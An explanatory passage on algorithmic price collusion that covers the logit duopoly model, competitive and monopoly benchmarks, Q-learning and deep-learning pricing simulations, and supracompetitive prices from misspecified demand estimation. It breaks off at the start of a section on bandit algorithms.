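# Collusion among pricing algorithms: how separate learning agents raise prices together, and what inspecting each one can show

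## Competitive prices, monopoly prices and agents that learn

A pricing algorithm is a computer program that sets prices or recommends them to the person who does. Hotels and airlines have used such programs for decades, and online sellers and filling stations adopted them later. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Older programs apply rules that a person wrote, while newer ones can learn their own by trial and error, with profit as the measure of success.

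Algorithmic collusion usually refers to the possibility that several pricing programs, each working for a different seller, end up charging buyers more than competition would allow. This can happen without anyone instructing the programs to do it and without the programs exchanging messages. The resulting price depends on all the programs together, so it is unclear how much an investigator can learn by reading one program's rule. Economists define "more than competition would allow" using two benchmark prices, which they can compute exactly in a model market.

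### A market with two firms

Calvano and colleagues ran their simulations in a simple model of price competition, and many later studies of pricing agents have kept it, often with the same numbers. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In every period both set a price at the same moment (economists call this Bertrand competition), and each customer then buys from one firm, buys from the other, or buys nothing. A formula known as logit demand gives the share of customers who choose firm 1:

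q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and a is the quality of the products. The number μ measures differentiation, or how different the products seem to customers. The smaller μ is, the more customers switch products over a small price difference. The last term stands for the "outside good", the option of buying nothing, whose appeal is a₀. The standard values are a = 2, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0, and each unit costs the firm c = 1 to supply. A firm's profit per potential customer is its margin, p − 1, times its share.

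The competitive benchmark is the one-shot equilibrium price, at which no firm gains by changing its own price if the firms play the market only once. A firm that raises its price earns more on each sale but loses some customers, partly to the rival and partly to the outside good. The gain and loss balance where p = c + μ/(1 − s), with s the firm's own share; *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) gives the derivation. Both firms meet this condition when each has 47.1% of the customers, which puts the price at 1 + 0.25/(1 − 0.471), or about 1.473. Each firm then earns about 0.223. The competitive price in this market is 47% above cost because the products differ. Some customers would rather pay a little more than switch, so each firm can charge above cost without any help from its rival.

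The monopoly price is the price that maximises the firms' joint profit. A single owner of both firms would worry only about customers who leave the market, not those who switch between the two products. The condition becomes p = c + μ/(1 − 2s), which gives a price of about 1.925 and a profit of about 0.337 per firm. The outside good keeps this price finite, as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out. When prices rise from 1.473 to 1.925, customers who still buy pay more, and the proportion who buy nothing rises from about 6% to 27%.

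When both firms charge 1.925, though, either one can earn more by undercutting the other. If firm B stays at 1.925, firm A's best price is about 1.66, where it takes enough customers from B to raise its profit to about 0.41.

| Situation | Price of A | Price of B | Share of A | Share of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the one-shot equilibrium price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47% | 47% | 0.223 | 0.223 |
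| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36% | 36% | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| A undercuts, B stays | 1.662 | 1.925 | 62% | 22% | 0.412 | 0.201 |

B now earns less than it would under ordinary competition. Its best reply to a price of 1.66 is about 1.55, A's best reply to that is about 1.51, and the two keep cutting until they reach 1.473, where neither firm gains by changing its price.

Any price above 1.473 in this market is a supracompetitive price, whatever causes it. To compare results across markets, researchers put outcomes on a scale. The profit gain measures how far profits lie between the two benchmarks:

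profit gain = (average profit − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223)

The price index applies the same idea to prices:

price index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The price index and the profit gain both equal 0 at the one-shot equilibrium and 1 at full monopoly, but they differ in between because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and hardly at all near the monopoly price. If both firms charge 1.699, halfway between those prices, the price index is 0.5 but the profit gain is about 0.71 (*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) gives 0.70 for the same midpoint). The profit gain can therefore be high even when prices are some way below the monopoly level.

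The price index and the profit gain disagree sharply when firms charge more than the monopoly price. If both firms charge 2.40, the price index is about 2.05, but 71% of customers buy nothing and the profit gain is about −0.19. On its own, that profit gain would suggest prices below the competitive level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports both measures for this reason. Lee uses "collusion index" for the measure based on profits, while Garra uses the same name and symbol for the one based on prices.

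### Why a patient firm may leave its price high

Real sellers usually face the same rivals repeatedly, so when a firm undercuts a rival today, its profit tomorrow depends on how the rival responds. How much tomorrow's profit matters depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. With δ = 0.95, a profit of 1 next period is worth 0.95 now, and a constant profit π in every period from now on is worth π/(1 − δ).

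The simplest form of retaliation is permanent. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) credits it to the economist James Friedman: each firm keeps its price high until anyone defects, and from then on charges the one-shot equilibrium price forever. Economists call this a grim trigger. Take two firms at the monopoly price which both follow it. A firm that holds its price earns 0.3375 in every period, worth 0.3375/(1 − δ). A firm that undercuts in the best possible way earns 0.4117 once and 0.2229 in every later period, worth 0.4117 + 0.2229 × δ/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good when

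δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39

For the same market, Calvano and colleagues put the threshold discount factor at about 0.4. At their standard discount factor of 0.95, holding the monopoly price is worth 6.75 and undercutting is worth 4.65. An impatient firm with a discount factor of 0.3 would undercut, because undercutting is worth 0.51 to it and holding the price is worth only 0.48.

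The threshold depends on how far a defecting firm is assumed to cut its price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a formula of the same form, but assumes that the firm drops all the way to the one-shot equilibrium price. In the market above, the firm would then earn only 0.368 in the first period, and the threshold would fall to about 0.21. A firm free to choose its price would pick 1.66 instead, so 0.39 is the relevant threshold.

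A single period of retaliation is also enough to deter a patient firm from undercutting. Undercutting brings a one-time extra profit of 0.074. If both firms then charge 1.473 for one period, the undercutter loses 0.115, or 0.109 after discounting at 0.95, so undercutting is unprofitable even if both prices return to 1.925 immediately afterwards. The threat is credible because a firm whose rival charges 1.473 can do no better than charge 1.473 itself.

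Patient firms will not necessarily reach the monopoly price. Two firms that charge 1.473 forever are also in equilibrium, and so are firms at many prices in between. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* reduces the market to three possible prices and firms that remember only one period, and still finds 101 pairs of strategies that form an equilibrium at some discount factor. A firm that raises its price to 1.925 while its rival stays at 1.473 earns about 0.118, roughly half the competitive profit. Human managers would find it easiest to coordinate by talking, which is why many economists have doubted that firms could do so without talking.

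### High prices, tacit collusion and agreements

People use "collusion" to mean high prices, the rewards and punishments that may keep prices high, or an agreement between the firms. Showing each one requires different evidence.

High prices can have many causes besides collusion. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of firms that lobby the government for a price floor above the competitive level. Regulation then keeps prices high, and no firm refrains from undercutting out of fear of its rivals. A pricing program may also charge high prices simply because it has not learned that a lower price would be more profitable. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes recent work that warns against conflating high algorithmic prices with algorithmic collusion.

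Tacit collusion means prices above the competitive level that a reward-punishment scheme sustains without communication or agreement. In such a scheme, firms respond to undercutting with low prices, which makes undercutting unprofitable. The grim trigger is one example, and a brief price war followed by a return to high prices is another. Harrington treats this causal link between a firm's price today and its rivals' later prices as the defining feature of collusion. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes tacit collusion more loosely, as the ability of a few firms to coordinate on higher prices even without an explicit agreement. The stricter definition is more useful for software because it can be checked by asking what would happen after a price cut. Price records seldom show this, since a scheme that works well leaves few price cuts to observe.

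An agreement is an exchange between firms, such as a promise among managers to keep prices high. It may fail to raise prices if members cheat, and firms can sustain high prices without one. Antitrust law has mostly targeted agreements and has been lenient towards tacit collusion, although what courts accept as an agreement is a separate question.

### Policies and Q-learning

In a simulation, an agent is a program that sets one firm's prices, and its policy is the rule for which price to set in each situation it can distinguish. In the standard set-up, the agent chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices from about 1.43 to 1.97 and remembers only the prices both firms charged in the last period, so it can distinguish 15 × 15 = 225 situations. Its policy is a lookup table with one row for each situation and one price in each row. For example, the agent might charge 1.93 if both firms charged 1.93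 last period, but 1.47 if the rival dropped to 1.66. There are 15 to the power 225 possible tables, a number with 265 digits. A researcher can read every row of a finished table, but the profit from charging the price in a row depends on the table the rival is using.

Q-learning is a method for arriving at such a table without any knowledge of demand or of the rival. The agent keeps a larger table, with an entry for each combination of situation and price, 225 × 15 = 3,375 in all. Each entry is an estimate of the discounted profit the agent will earn in the long run if it charges that price in that situation and chooses well afterwards. The policy follows directly: in each situation, take the price with the highest entry. After every period the agent corrects the one entry it has just used:

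new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best next value)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and the best next value is the highest entry in the row for the agent's new situation. Suppose α = 0.15, the discount factor δ = 0.95 and the old estimate is 5.0. The agent charges the price, earns 0.30, and lands in a situation whose best entry is 5.2. This experience implies a value of 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24, so the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × 5.24 = 4.25 + 0.786, or about 5.036. (For scale, earning the one-shot equilibrium profit in every period forever is worth about 4.46 at this discount factor, and earning the monopoly profit is worth about 6.75.) The update changes only one of the 3,375 entries, so the method learns slowly.

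An agent that always took the price with the highest entry might never find out that another price is better. It therefore has to explore, which means sometimes trying prices that currently look worse to learn what they earn. Calvano and colleagues let their agents pick a price at random with a probability that starts at 1 and shrinks steadily. In the experiment they study most closely, the probability is still about 67% after 100,000 periods and falls below 2% after a million. Exploration reduces profit while it lasts, and the programmer, not the agent, fixes its schedule in advance.

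Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best policy for a single agent in an unchanging environment, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation often enough. The proof does not carry over to a market with a second learning agent. For example, each agent's table has an entry for charging 1.93 after a period in which both firms charged 1.93. While the rival also charges 1.93 in that situation, the agent earns about 0.34. If the rival then learns to undercut to 1.66, the agent earns about 0.20, and its estimate is out of date. Correcting the estimate changes the agent's own behaviour, which makes some of the rival's estimates out of date. Random exploration by either agent also adds noise to what the other observes. Calvano and colleagues stress that two such agents are not guaranteed to settle on stable policies. Even if they do, neither policy is guaranteed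 to be a best response, which is the policy that earns an agent the most against its rival's policy. Researchers therefore have to let the agents run and check the outcome afterwards, which is how Calvano and colleagues found prices well above the competitive level.

Q-learning may not closely resemble commercial pricing software. Calvano and colleagues chose it because it is popular among computer scientists and has few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning, but they concede that little is known about the software firms use. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread or especially important in real pricing. Results from Q-learning are best read as showing what can happen between simple learning programs, not how often it happens in real markets.

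### Independent algorithms and common algorithms

The two agents in these simulations are independent. They may run identical code, but each keeps its own table and learns about the other only through the prices and its own profits. Harrington imagines a commercial equivalent. A manager who is unhappy with her firm's profits buys a learning program that she does not understand. The manager of a competing firm does the same, and neither knows about the other's purchase. Profits dip a little at first, then prices and profits rise together, and both managers decide separately to keep the software.

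A common pricing algorithm, by contrast, is one vendor's software that several competitors use to set or recommend their prices. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* presents later research by Harrington on competing firms that adopt a third party's algorithm. The software may also compute a firm's price from nonpublic competitor data, such as rivals' signed rents or occupancy. Prices can then rise together without any agent having learned to punish a rival for undercutting, because the firms' pricing decisions were never fully separate.

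Competitors that share a pricing algorithm and competitors that use independent learning agents may harm buyers equally, but the evidence differs. A shared algorithm involves contracts, a vendor and data that someone had to hand over. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that current antitrust law can readily deal with shared confidential data because the sharing is itself direct evidence of a conspiracy. Independent learning agents leave no such evidence, so an investigator has only the prices, the programs and the results of running them.

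## How Q-learning agents reached high prices in simulation

The simulations of Calvano and colleagues are the best-known evidence that independent pricing agents can raise prices together. They placed two Q-learning agents in the market described above, had each maximise its own profit, and let them set prices until both policies stopped changing. Most pairs ended up charging well above the one-shot equilibrium price of 1.473. Economists have since argued about why the prices stayed high and whether real firms could repeat the process.

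### How the experiment worked

Each run of the simulation, which the researchers call a session, starts with two agents that have no experience of each other. Each entry in an agent's table starts at the long-run profit that entry's price would earn against a rival that picks prices at random. Both agents then follow the standard set-up described earlier, with 15 prices and a memory of one period.

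The session ends when neither policy has changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row. The researchers capped sessions at a billion periods, but nearly all settled before then.

Chance affects what the agents learn, so Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for every setting. They tried 10,000 settings, combining 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 speeds at which exploration fades. Random exploration reaches each table entry about 450 times at the slowest speed but only about four times at the fastest, which is barely enough to learn anything. They studied one representative setting most closely, with a learning rate of 0.15 and about 20 random visits per entry.

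Sessions with little exploration settled after about 400,000 periods, while those with a lot took several million. Sessions in the middle of the exploration range took 850,000 periods on average. The policies settled only once exploration had almost ended.

### Prices and profits after learning

The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the settings, and 85% in the representative one. If both firms charged the same price, a profit gain of 85% would correspond to a price index of about 0.65 and a price of about 1.77, below the monopoly price of 1.925.

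In the representative setting, the two agents settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on different constant prices in another 37%. The remaining sessions ended in price cycles, most of which repeated every two periods. Sessions with cycles of three or more periods had a somewhat lower profit gain, 79%, and Calvano and colleagues suggest that these longer cycles reflect the difficulty of coordinating purely by trial and error.

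A small part of the profit gain could come from the list of prices the agents choose from. The 15 prices do not include the exact one-shot equilibrium price, and two agents that both charged the next price above it would show a profit gain of about 12%. This effect is far too small to explain a gain of 85%, but it matters for results close to zero.

Calvano and colleagues ran two checks on markets where a reward-punishment scheme cannot work. In the first, they made the agents impatient by lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35. The profit gain fell to 16%, and the decline began well before the factor reached 0.39, the threshold computed above for holding the monopoly price. In the second, they removed the agents' memory, so that neither could respond to a price cut, and the profit gain was only slightly higher than the list of prices would produce by itself. The researchers conclude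 that their agents do learn to compete when competing is the only equilibrium, and that the patient agents with memory must have learned something more sophisticated.

Not all the results fit the theory. As the discount factor fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose again slightly, although a less patient agent should have even less reason to keep its price high. The researchers attribute the rise to the discount factor's effect on how quickly new experience replaces old estimates, which can disrupt learning. They also discuss an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which firms chose quantities instead of prices, and agents that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted output even more than the others. High prices in that simulation may have come from agents that failed to learn what was best for them.

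### Changes to the market

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market in various ways, keeping the learning rate and the exploration schedule of the representative setting.

| Change to the standard market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's unit cost lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 76% |
| One firm's unit cost lowered from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
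| Small random changes in demand | 80% |
| Larger random changes in demand | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

Economists expect collusion to be harder with more firms, and the profit gain in the simulations fell as firms were added. Part of the fall reflects poorer learning. A Q-table has around 50,000 entries with three firms and over 750,000 with four, so the same amount of exploration visits each entry far less often. With more exploration and a lower learning rate, the profit gain for three firms rose to nearly 75%. In early laboratory experiments with human sellers, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four, although some later experiments found more of it.

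Differences in cost had a modest effect, and the firm with the higher cost received a disproportionate share of the gain. To maximise joint profit, the low-cost firm would have to sell more and the high-cost firm less. The high-cost firm would then lose profit unless its rival compensated it, and the agents cannot pay each other, so they settled on prices that yielded less than the maximum joint profit.

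In the simulations with random demand, the appeal of buying nothing took one of three values each period, and the agents chose their prices without seeing which. This made learning noisier but reduced the profit gain by only 5 to 15 percentage points. Random entry and exit disrupted collusion the most. The agents responded mildly to price cuts, and a sizeable fraction of the cuts were profitable.

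Most of these tests make a single change to one simple market, while a real market may have several of these complications at once. The researchers also did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs that its rival cannot observe. Such changes would make it hard for the rival to tell whether a price cut reflects lower costs or an attempt to take its customers.

### What happened after a forced price cut

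Calvano and colleagues used a forced-deviation test to find out why neither agent undercut the other. Once a trained pair had settled on its prices, they made one agent charge a lower price for a single period. In the main version, this was the price that would earn that agent the most in that period, given the rival's price. The rival followed its learned policy throughout, and the deviating agent returned to its own policy in the next period. The researchers ran this test on all 1,000 sessions of the representative setting and repeated it with every other possible price cut.

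Among pairs that had settled on the same price, the most frequent was 1.78. If one agent then cuts its price to 1.58, its profit rises from about 0.32 to about 0.35 for one period. In the next period, its rival drops to about 1.54 and the first agent to about 1.55, which lowers the first agent's profit to about 0.25. This drop below the original profit is more than twice the earlier gain, and prices take several more periods to recover. Overall, the cut reduces the agent's discounted profit by about 3%.

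The other sessions were similar. The price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and prices usually returned to their old level after 5 to 7 periods. None of the pairs had learned a grim trigger, the strategy of answering a price cut with permanent retaliation. Calvano and colleagues explain that this strategy was unlikely to survive the learning phase, because one agent would soon cut its price while exploring and both would then be stuck at low prices. The retaliation was also milder than it could have been, since prices stayed above the one-shot equilibrium price.

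The researchers call this pattern a reward-punishment scheme, mainly because the rival's response makes undercutting unprofitable. The response was also larger than expected under a more mechanical explanation, in which a pair of policies simply drifts back to its resting point after any disturbance. A small price cut should then lead to a small movement back, but when the researchers forced one agent from 1.78 to 1.74, both agents charged about 1.55 in the following period. The deviating agent lowered its own price further as soon as it regained control, even though its rival had not yet reacted, which suggests that its policy already took the rival's response into account. Across the learning settings, harsher responses were also correlated with higher profits (0.76).

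This reading is disputed. The test shows how two finished policies respond to a price cut, but not that the agents kept prices high during learning because they had found undercutting unprofitable. Agents that fail to find their best policy can also end up with high prices, a possibility that *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) raises. Calvano and colleagues answer that the policies were close to optimal, since both agents played a best response in about half of the representative sessions and lost very little in the rest.

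### Firms that take turns

In the simulations so far, both firms set their prices at the same time. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, considers this unrealistic for software that can react whenever a rival changes its price. Klein's two Q-learning agents take turns setting prices, so each price lasts two periods, and each agent bases its choice only on its rival's current price.

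The market is simpler too. The products are identical, costs are zero, and the agents choose from seven prices between 0 and 1. All customers buy from the cheaper firm, and they buy 1 − p units in total at a price of p. If both firms charge 0.5, they share the monopoly profit and earn 0.125 each. A firm that undercuts to one third earns about 0.22 while its rival earns nothing, so undercutting is much more tempting than in the market with differentiated products.

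In 667 of 1,000 runs, the agents nevertheless reached an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and in 241 of these they reached the monopoly price. Klein's benchmark is the average profit from a cycle in which firms undercut each other step by step until one raises its price again, about 0.061 per firm. Even quite competitive firms may price this way when they take turns, so Klein's test is stricter than a comparison with pricing at cost.

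Klein ran the forced-deviation test on the 241 pairs at the monopoly price. A price cut set off a downward spiral that cost the deviating firm more than it had gained, and after a few periods the price returned to 0.5. In each run the price jumped back in one step, but the timing differed between runs, so averaging across them makes the recovery look gradual and can hide how the agents behave.

When Klein allowed 25 prices instead of seven, average profits stayed above the benchmark, but the agents reached almost no equilibria. Most pairs settled into a cycle in which the price fell gradually and then jumped. The same agent always bore the cost of raising the price, while the other waited and earned more. Buyers still paid prices above the competitive level on average, but the agent that raised the price was not playing a best response. These runs are much weaker evidence of tacit collusion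 than the 667 equilibria.

*Algorithmic collusion under sequential pricing and stochastic costs* (Ballestero, 2026) kept the alternating moves and let costs fluctuate at random. The agents still earned supracompetitive profits, but uncertainty about costs made it harder for them to coordinate.

### Learning time

Anyone applying these results to real firms has to explain how the firms would get through the learning phase. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, converts the average learning time of 850,000 periods into calendar time. Even at 30 price changes an hour, the most that Amazon's interface for sellers allowed, learning would take more than three years. At one change an hour, it would take about 97 years. For much of that time, the agents would charge real customers random prices.

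The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, a profit that arrives 100 periods from now is worth less than 1% of its face value today. Profits earned after several hundred thousand periods of learning therefore add practically nothing to the firm's objective.

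Calvano and colleagues concede that the time scale is an open issue, but they note that profits begin to rise long before the policies settle, even after accounting for random prices averaging above the competitive level. This partly answers the objection, though the early gains are modest.

They also reply that a firm could train its agent offline, in a simulated market where a whole session takes a few seconds of computing time, before letting it set real prices. Programs that play board games learn this way, but a pricing agent has to coordinate with a rival, and it may have learned to do so in a way that only its training partner shares. When the researchers rematched trained agents with new partners, most of the profit gain disappeared at first, though it recovered far faster than it had first developed. A simulated market may also differ from the real one.

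*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) studies this problem with a framework in which each firm chooses a pretrained policy and a rule for adapting it once the agent meets its rival. The policy may be competitive, naively cooperative or robustly collusive. The researchers can then test whether collusion emerges when each firm chooses the combination that serves it best.

A different response is to use agents that learn faster. Q-learning with a table estimates the value of each price separately, so experience with a price of 1.78 doesn't directly change the estimate for 1.82. If a neural network replaces the table, experience with one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices. Hettich used this method, deep Q-learning, and found that agents settled sooner, though Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, judges the improvement too small to make the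 time scale commercially plausible.

Frick uses a more recent method called soft actor-critic, in which each agent has two neural networks. The critic estimates how profitable each price is in each situation. The actor turns the last period's prices into a range of likely new prices, from which the agent draws one at random. Training adjusts the width of this range, so the agent can explore widely in situations it knows little about and stay close to one price where the best choice is clear. The agents can set any price within the usual limits. They maximise average profit instead of discounted profit, so there is no need to choose a discount factor for very short periods.

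Frick ran 100 simulations in the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each lasted 50,000 periods, or about six years if a period is an hour. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then climbed. At the end, Frick stopped the learning, removed the randomness from the policies, and forced each agent in turn to make the most profitable one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. In those cases, the rival responded with a low price, and the two agents then matched each other's prices as they gradually raised them again.

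These agents learned much faster than Q-learning agents but were much less successful. Their average profit gain was about 30%, compared with 85% in the representative Q-learning setting, and individual simulations ranged from 10% to 60%. Frick's benchmark for two agents that draw prices uniformly at random from the whole range is higher, at 40%. With three firms the average was about 25%, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 30% of cases.

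The 36% figure is also weaker evidence of a reward-punishment scheme than the path of prices after the cut, because a price cut can be unprofitable without any retaliation, as it is at the one-shot equilibrium price. After 10,000 periods, when Frick's agents were still charging close to that price, 41% of the forced cuts were unprofitable. The share fell to 29% after 30,000 periods and then rose to 36%. The remaining cuts were profitable, but usually by only a few hundredths of a percent, so an agent lost very little by not undercutting.

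Frick's results also show that agents can learn quickly and earn high profits without tacitly colluding. Another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices are set hourly. Those agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a competitor could have undercut them without being punished. Having an agent estimate what its other prices would have earned also speeds up learning, but Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, found that it led to competitive prices when agents gave no weight to future profits.

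Frick's work considerably weakens the objection about time but does not remove it, because six years is still a long time for a firm to wait. Like the original, Frick's market has stable demand and identical costs. Frick also acknowledges that focusing on the successful cases overstates how reliably such agents learn to collude, since firms are less likely to deploy software that often fails to settle.

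### Identical programs

The second objection in *Artificial Collusion* concerns how the two firms came to use matching software, which a faster algorithm would not explain. In the standard simulation, both firms use Q-learning, start at the same moment, choose from the same list of prices, and have the same learning rate and exploration schedule. Both firms also keep using this program, although den Boer and colleagues found that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed it, so a firm free to choose its software would have reason to switch. They argue that such close synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement, in which case the agents would not have colluded on their own.

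Carissimo and Nax (2025) develop this argument by treating the choice of parameters as a game that the firms' designers play before their algorithms compete on price. Carissimo and Nax conclude that matching the parameters closely enough to produce collusion typically requires the designers to collude explicitly, which they call "algorithm orchestration".

Klein reports similar results when the two agents have different learning rates, so their settings do not have to match exactly. Both were still Q-learning agents, however, and Calvano and colleagues leave open what happens when different kinds of algorithm compete. Frick takes the choice of software as given and studies only what happens afterwards. On this view, firms first choose their software, the simulations describe the stage that follows, and faster learning would make entering that stage more attractive to a firm.

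Higher prices do not always require every firm to use the same software. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) had people set prices in the same market as self-learning algorithms and varied how many firms used an algorithm. In markets with two firms, prices rose or stayed the same as more firms used algorithms. In markets with three, algorithms weakened competition if the human sellers were inexperienced, but only when most of the firms used algorithms.

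## High prices without any threat of retaliation

The agents that Calvano and colleagues trained answered a price cut with low prices. Other pricing programs cannot retaliate because they neither observe nor remember a rival's price, yet they too can end up charging more than the one-shot equilibrium price. In most of the known cases, each firm misjudges how its sales depend on its own price. In one case neither firm makes a mistake, and that case has divided researchers over what "collusion" means.

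### Estimating demand without the rival's price

A firm can set prices by fitting a demand curve to its own past prices and sales, charging the price that maximises profit on that curve, and repeating this as new sales come in. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) describes this as common practice. Firms often leave competitors' prices out of the estimate because they cannot see them in time or because a smaller model is easier to handle.

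Take two firms with no costs, each facing this demand:

sales = 10 − 2 × own price + rival's price

If both firms knew the formula, each would respond to a rival's price of p by charging (10 + p)/4, and both would end up charging the one-shot equilibrium price of 3.33. Each firm earns 22.2 when both charge that price, and 25 when both charge the monopoly price of 5.

Now suppose that neither firm records its rival's price. If firm A goes from 3 to 4 while B stays at 3, A's sales fall from 7 to 5, and A correctly infers that it loses two sales for each unit it adds to its price. If B happens to go from 3 to 4 at the same time, A's sales fall only from 7 to 6. A then estimates its demand as 10 minus its own price, and the most profitable price under that estimate is 5. B's records lead to the same estimate, so both firms charge 5.

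Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. New sales data do not expose the error, because each firm expects to sell 5 units at a price of 5 and does sell 5. Neither firm learns what would happen if it changed its price alone. If its rival kept charging 5, a firm that charged 3.75 would sell 7.5 units and earn 28.1.

The two prices do not have to move exactly together. Suppose that in a firm's past data, the rival's price rose by r on average when the firm raised its own price by 1. The firm then estimates that it loses 2 − r sales for each unit it adds to its price, and two such firms settle at a price of 10/(3 − r).

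| r | Estimated sales lost per unit of price | Final price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.86 | 20.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.00 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If the prices have tended to move in opposite directions, r is negative and the firms charge less than the one-shot equilibrium price, so the error can help buyers as well as hurt them.

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) showed that two sellers who estimate demand this way can settle below, at or above the one-shot equilibrium price. They built on work that Kirman began in the 1970s. For each target price, they constructed a history of three periods after which both sellers stay at that price. Baek and colleagues point out that this construction shows which prices can persist but not which ones firms are likely to reach.

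### Where the prices settle

Baek and colleagues assume a more ordinary price history. Each firm first draws prices at random around some average, independently of the others, and then switches to estimating and optimising without further experiments. The firms are identical, and demand is linear with random shocks. The theorems apply in the limit where both phases are long.

Since the first prices are independent, each firm's first estimate is about right, and its first optimised price is close to a best reply to its rival's average price. Suppose both firms began around 2. The best reply to 2 is 3, so both raise their prices to about 3 at the same time. Both firms' data now include this joint rise, so a higher price seems to lose few sales. Each firm then estimates that the best price is higher still, and each further rise strengthens the correlation between their prices.

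If both firms start above the one-shot equilibrium price, at an average of 4, they first cut towards 3.5. The joint cut also creates a correlation, which raises the estimated best price back to 4, where prices stop moving. Baek and colleagues prove the general pattern for firms with the same starting average and very little random variation around it. In this market, prices that start below 3.33 climb to 5, ending higher than prices that start between 3.33 and 5, which stay where they began.

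Firms with different starting averages also end up above the one-shot equilibrium price if all of them start above their best replies to the others' average, or all start below. Starting averages of 4 and 4.5 meet this condition, but 2 and 5 do not, because the first firm would raise its price and the second would cut its price. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of averages meet the condition. If the starting prices cluster in a common band, the chance of meeting it is at least 37.5% for two firms in a market like this one and at least 42% for ten. In the Q-learning simulations, by contrast, adding firms lowered the profit gain.

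Simulations with short histories give more mixed results. When both firms started just below the one-shot equilibrium price, about a quarter of the runs stayed near it and the rest moved close to the monopoly price. More random variation in the first phase lowered final prices, since it gave each firm more evidence of what happens when it alone changes its price. Baek and colleagues also simulated apartment rents in Greater Boston using published demand estimates, and found supracompetitive prices across a broad range of starting conditions. Because they set costs so that actual rents were the competitive benchmark, the simulation cannot show whether actual rents were too high.

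All these results assume that firms stop experimenting. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) let sellers keep adding small random changes to their prices. They compare "oblivious" sellers, who ignore rivals' prices, with "informed" sellers, who include those prices in their estimates. When all sellers are oblivious and the random changes fade over time, average prices settle, but at a level that differs from run to run. In simulations with two sellers, most runs ended above the one-shot equilibrium price when both sellers reduced their experiments on the same schedule. When one seller experimented much more than the other, final prices clustered around the equilibrium price. Wu and Zeevi regard high prices as possible but fragile, because they doubt that firms would match their experiments without coordinating.

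They also argue that each oblivious seller has a reason to experiment with its prices more than its rivals do. A seller whose prices vary much more than its rivals' eventually estimates correctly how its own price affects its demand and charges a best reply, while the rivals generally keep losing profit. If all sellers experiment at a constant rate forever, prices converge to the one-shot equilibrium, but the sellers bear the cost of the experiments. Informed sellers reach that equilibrium without this cost, so modelling the rival's price is the better choice whatever the others do.

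The weak step is the move to constant experimentation. Wu and Zeevi prove that an oblivious seller can lose by experimenting less than its rival, but it sees only its own prices and sales, which may not reveal the loss. Their comparison of oblivious and informed sellers then assumes that the oblivious ones experiment constantly. The two papers are compatible, and which one better describes a real market depends largely on whether the market's pricing software keeps trying independent price changes.

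Neither firm in the worked example is tacitly colluding, because neither has a policy of punishing the other for cutting its price. If one firm cut its price from 5 to 3.75, the other would see its own sales fall from 5 to 3.75 without knowing why. The high price is an error that happens to benefit both firms. A manager's motive could still matter. Wu and Zeevi note that opaque software gives sellers plausible deniability, so a firm might deliberately leave out its rival's price, expecting higher prices to follow.

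### Agents that experiment in step

Firms can make the same mistake without estimating a demand curve. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied bandit algorithms in *Algorithmic Collusion*. These algorithms track the average profit from each price on a list and balance charging the price with the highest average so far against trying others. The version they used adds a bonus to each average and charges the price with the highest total. The bonus is larger for prices the program has seldom tried.

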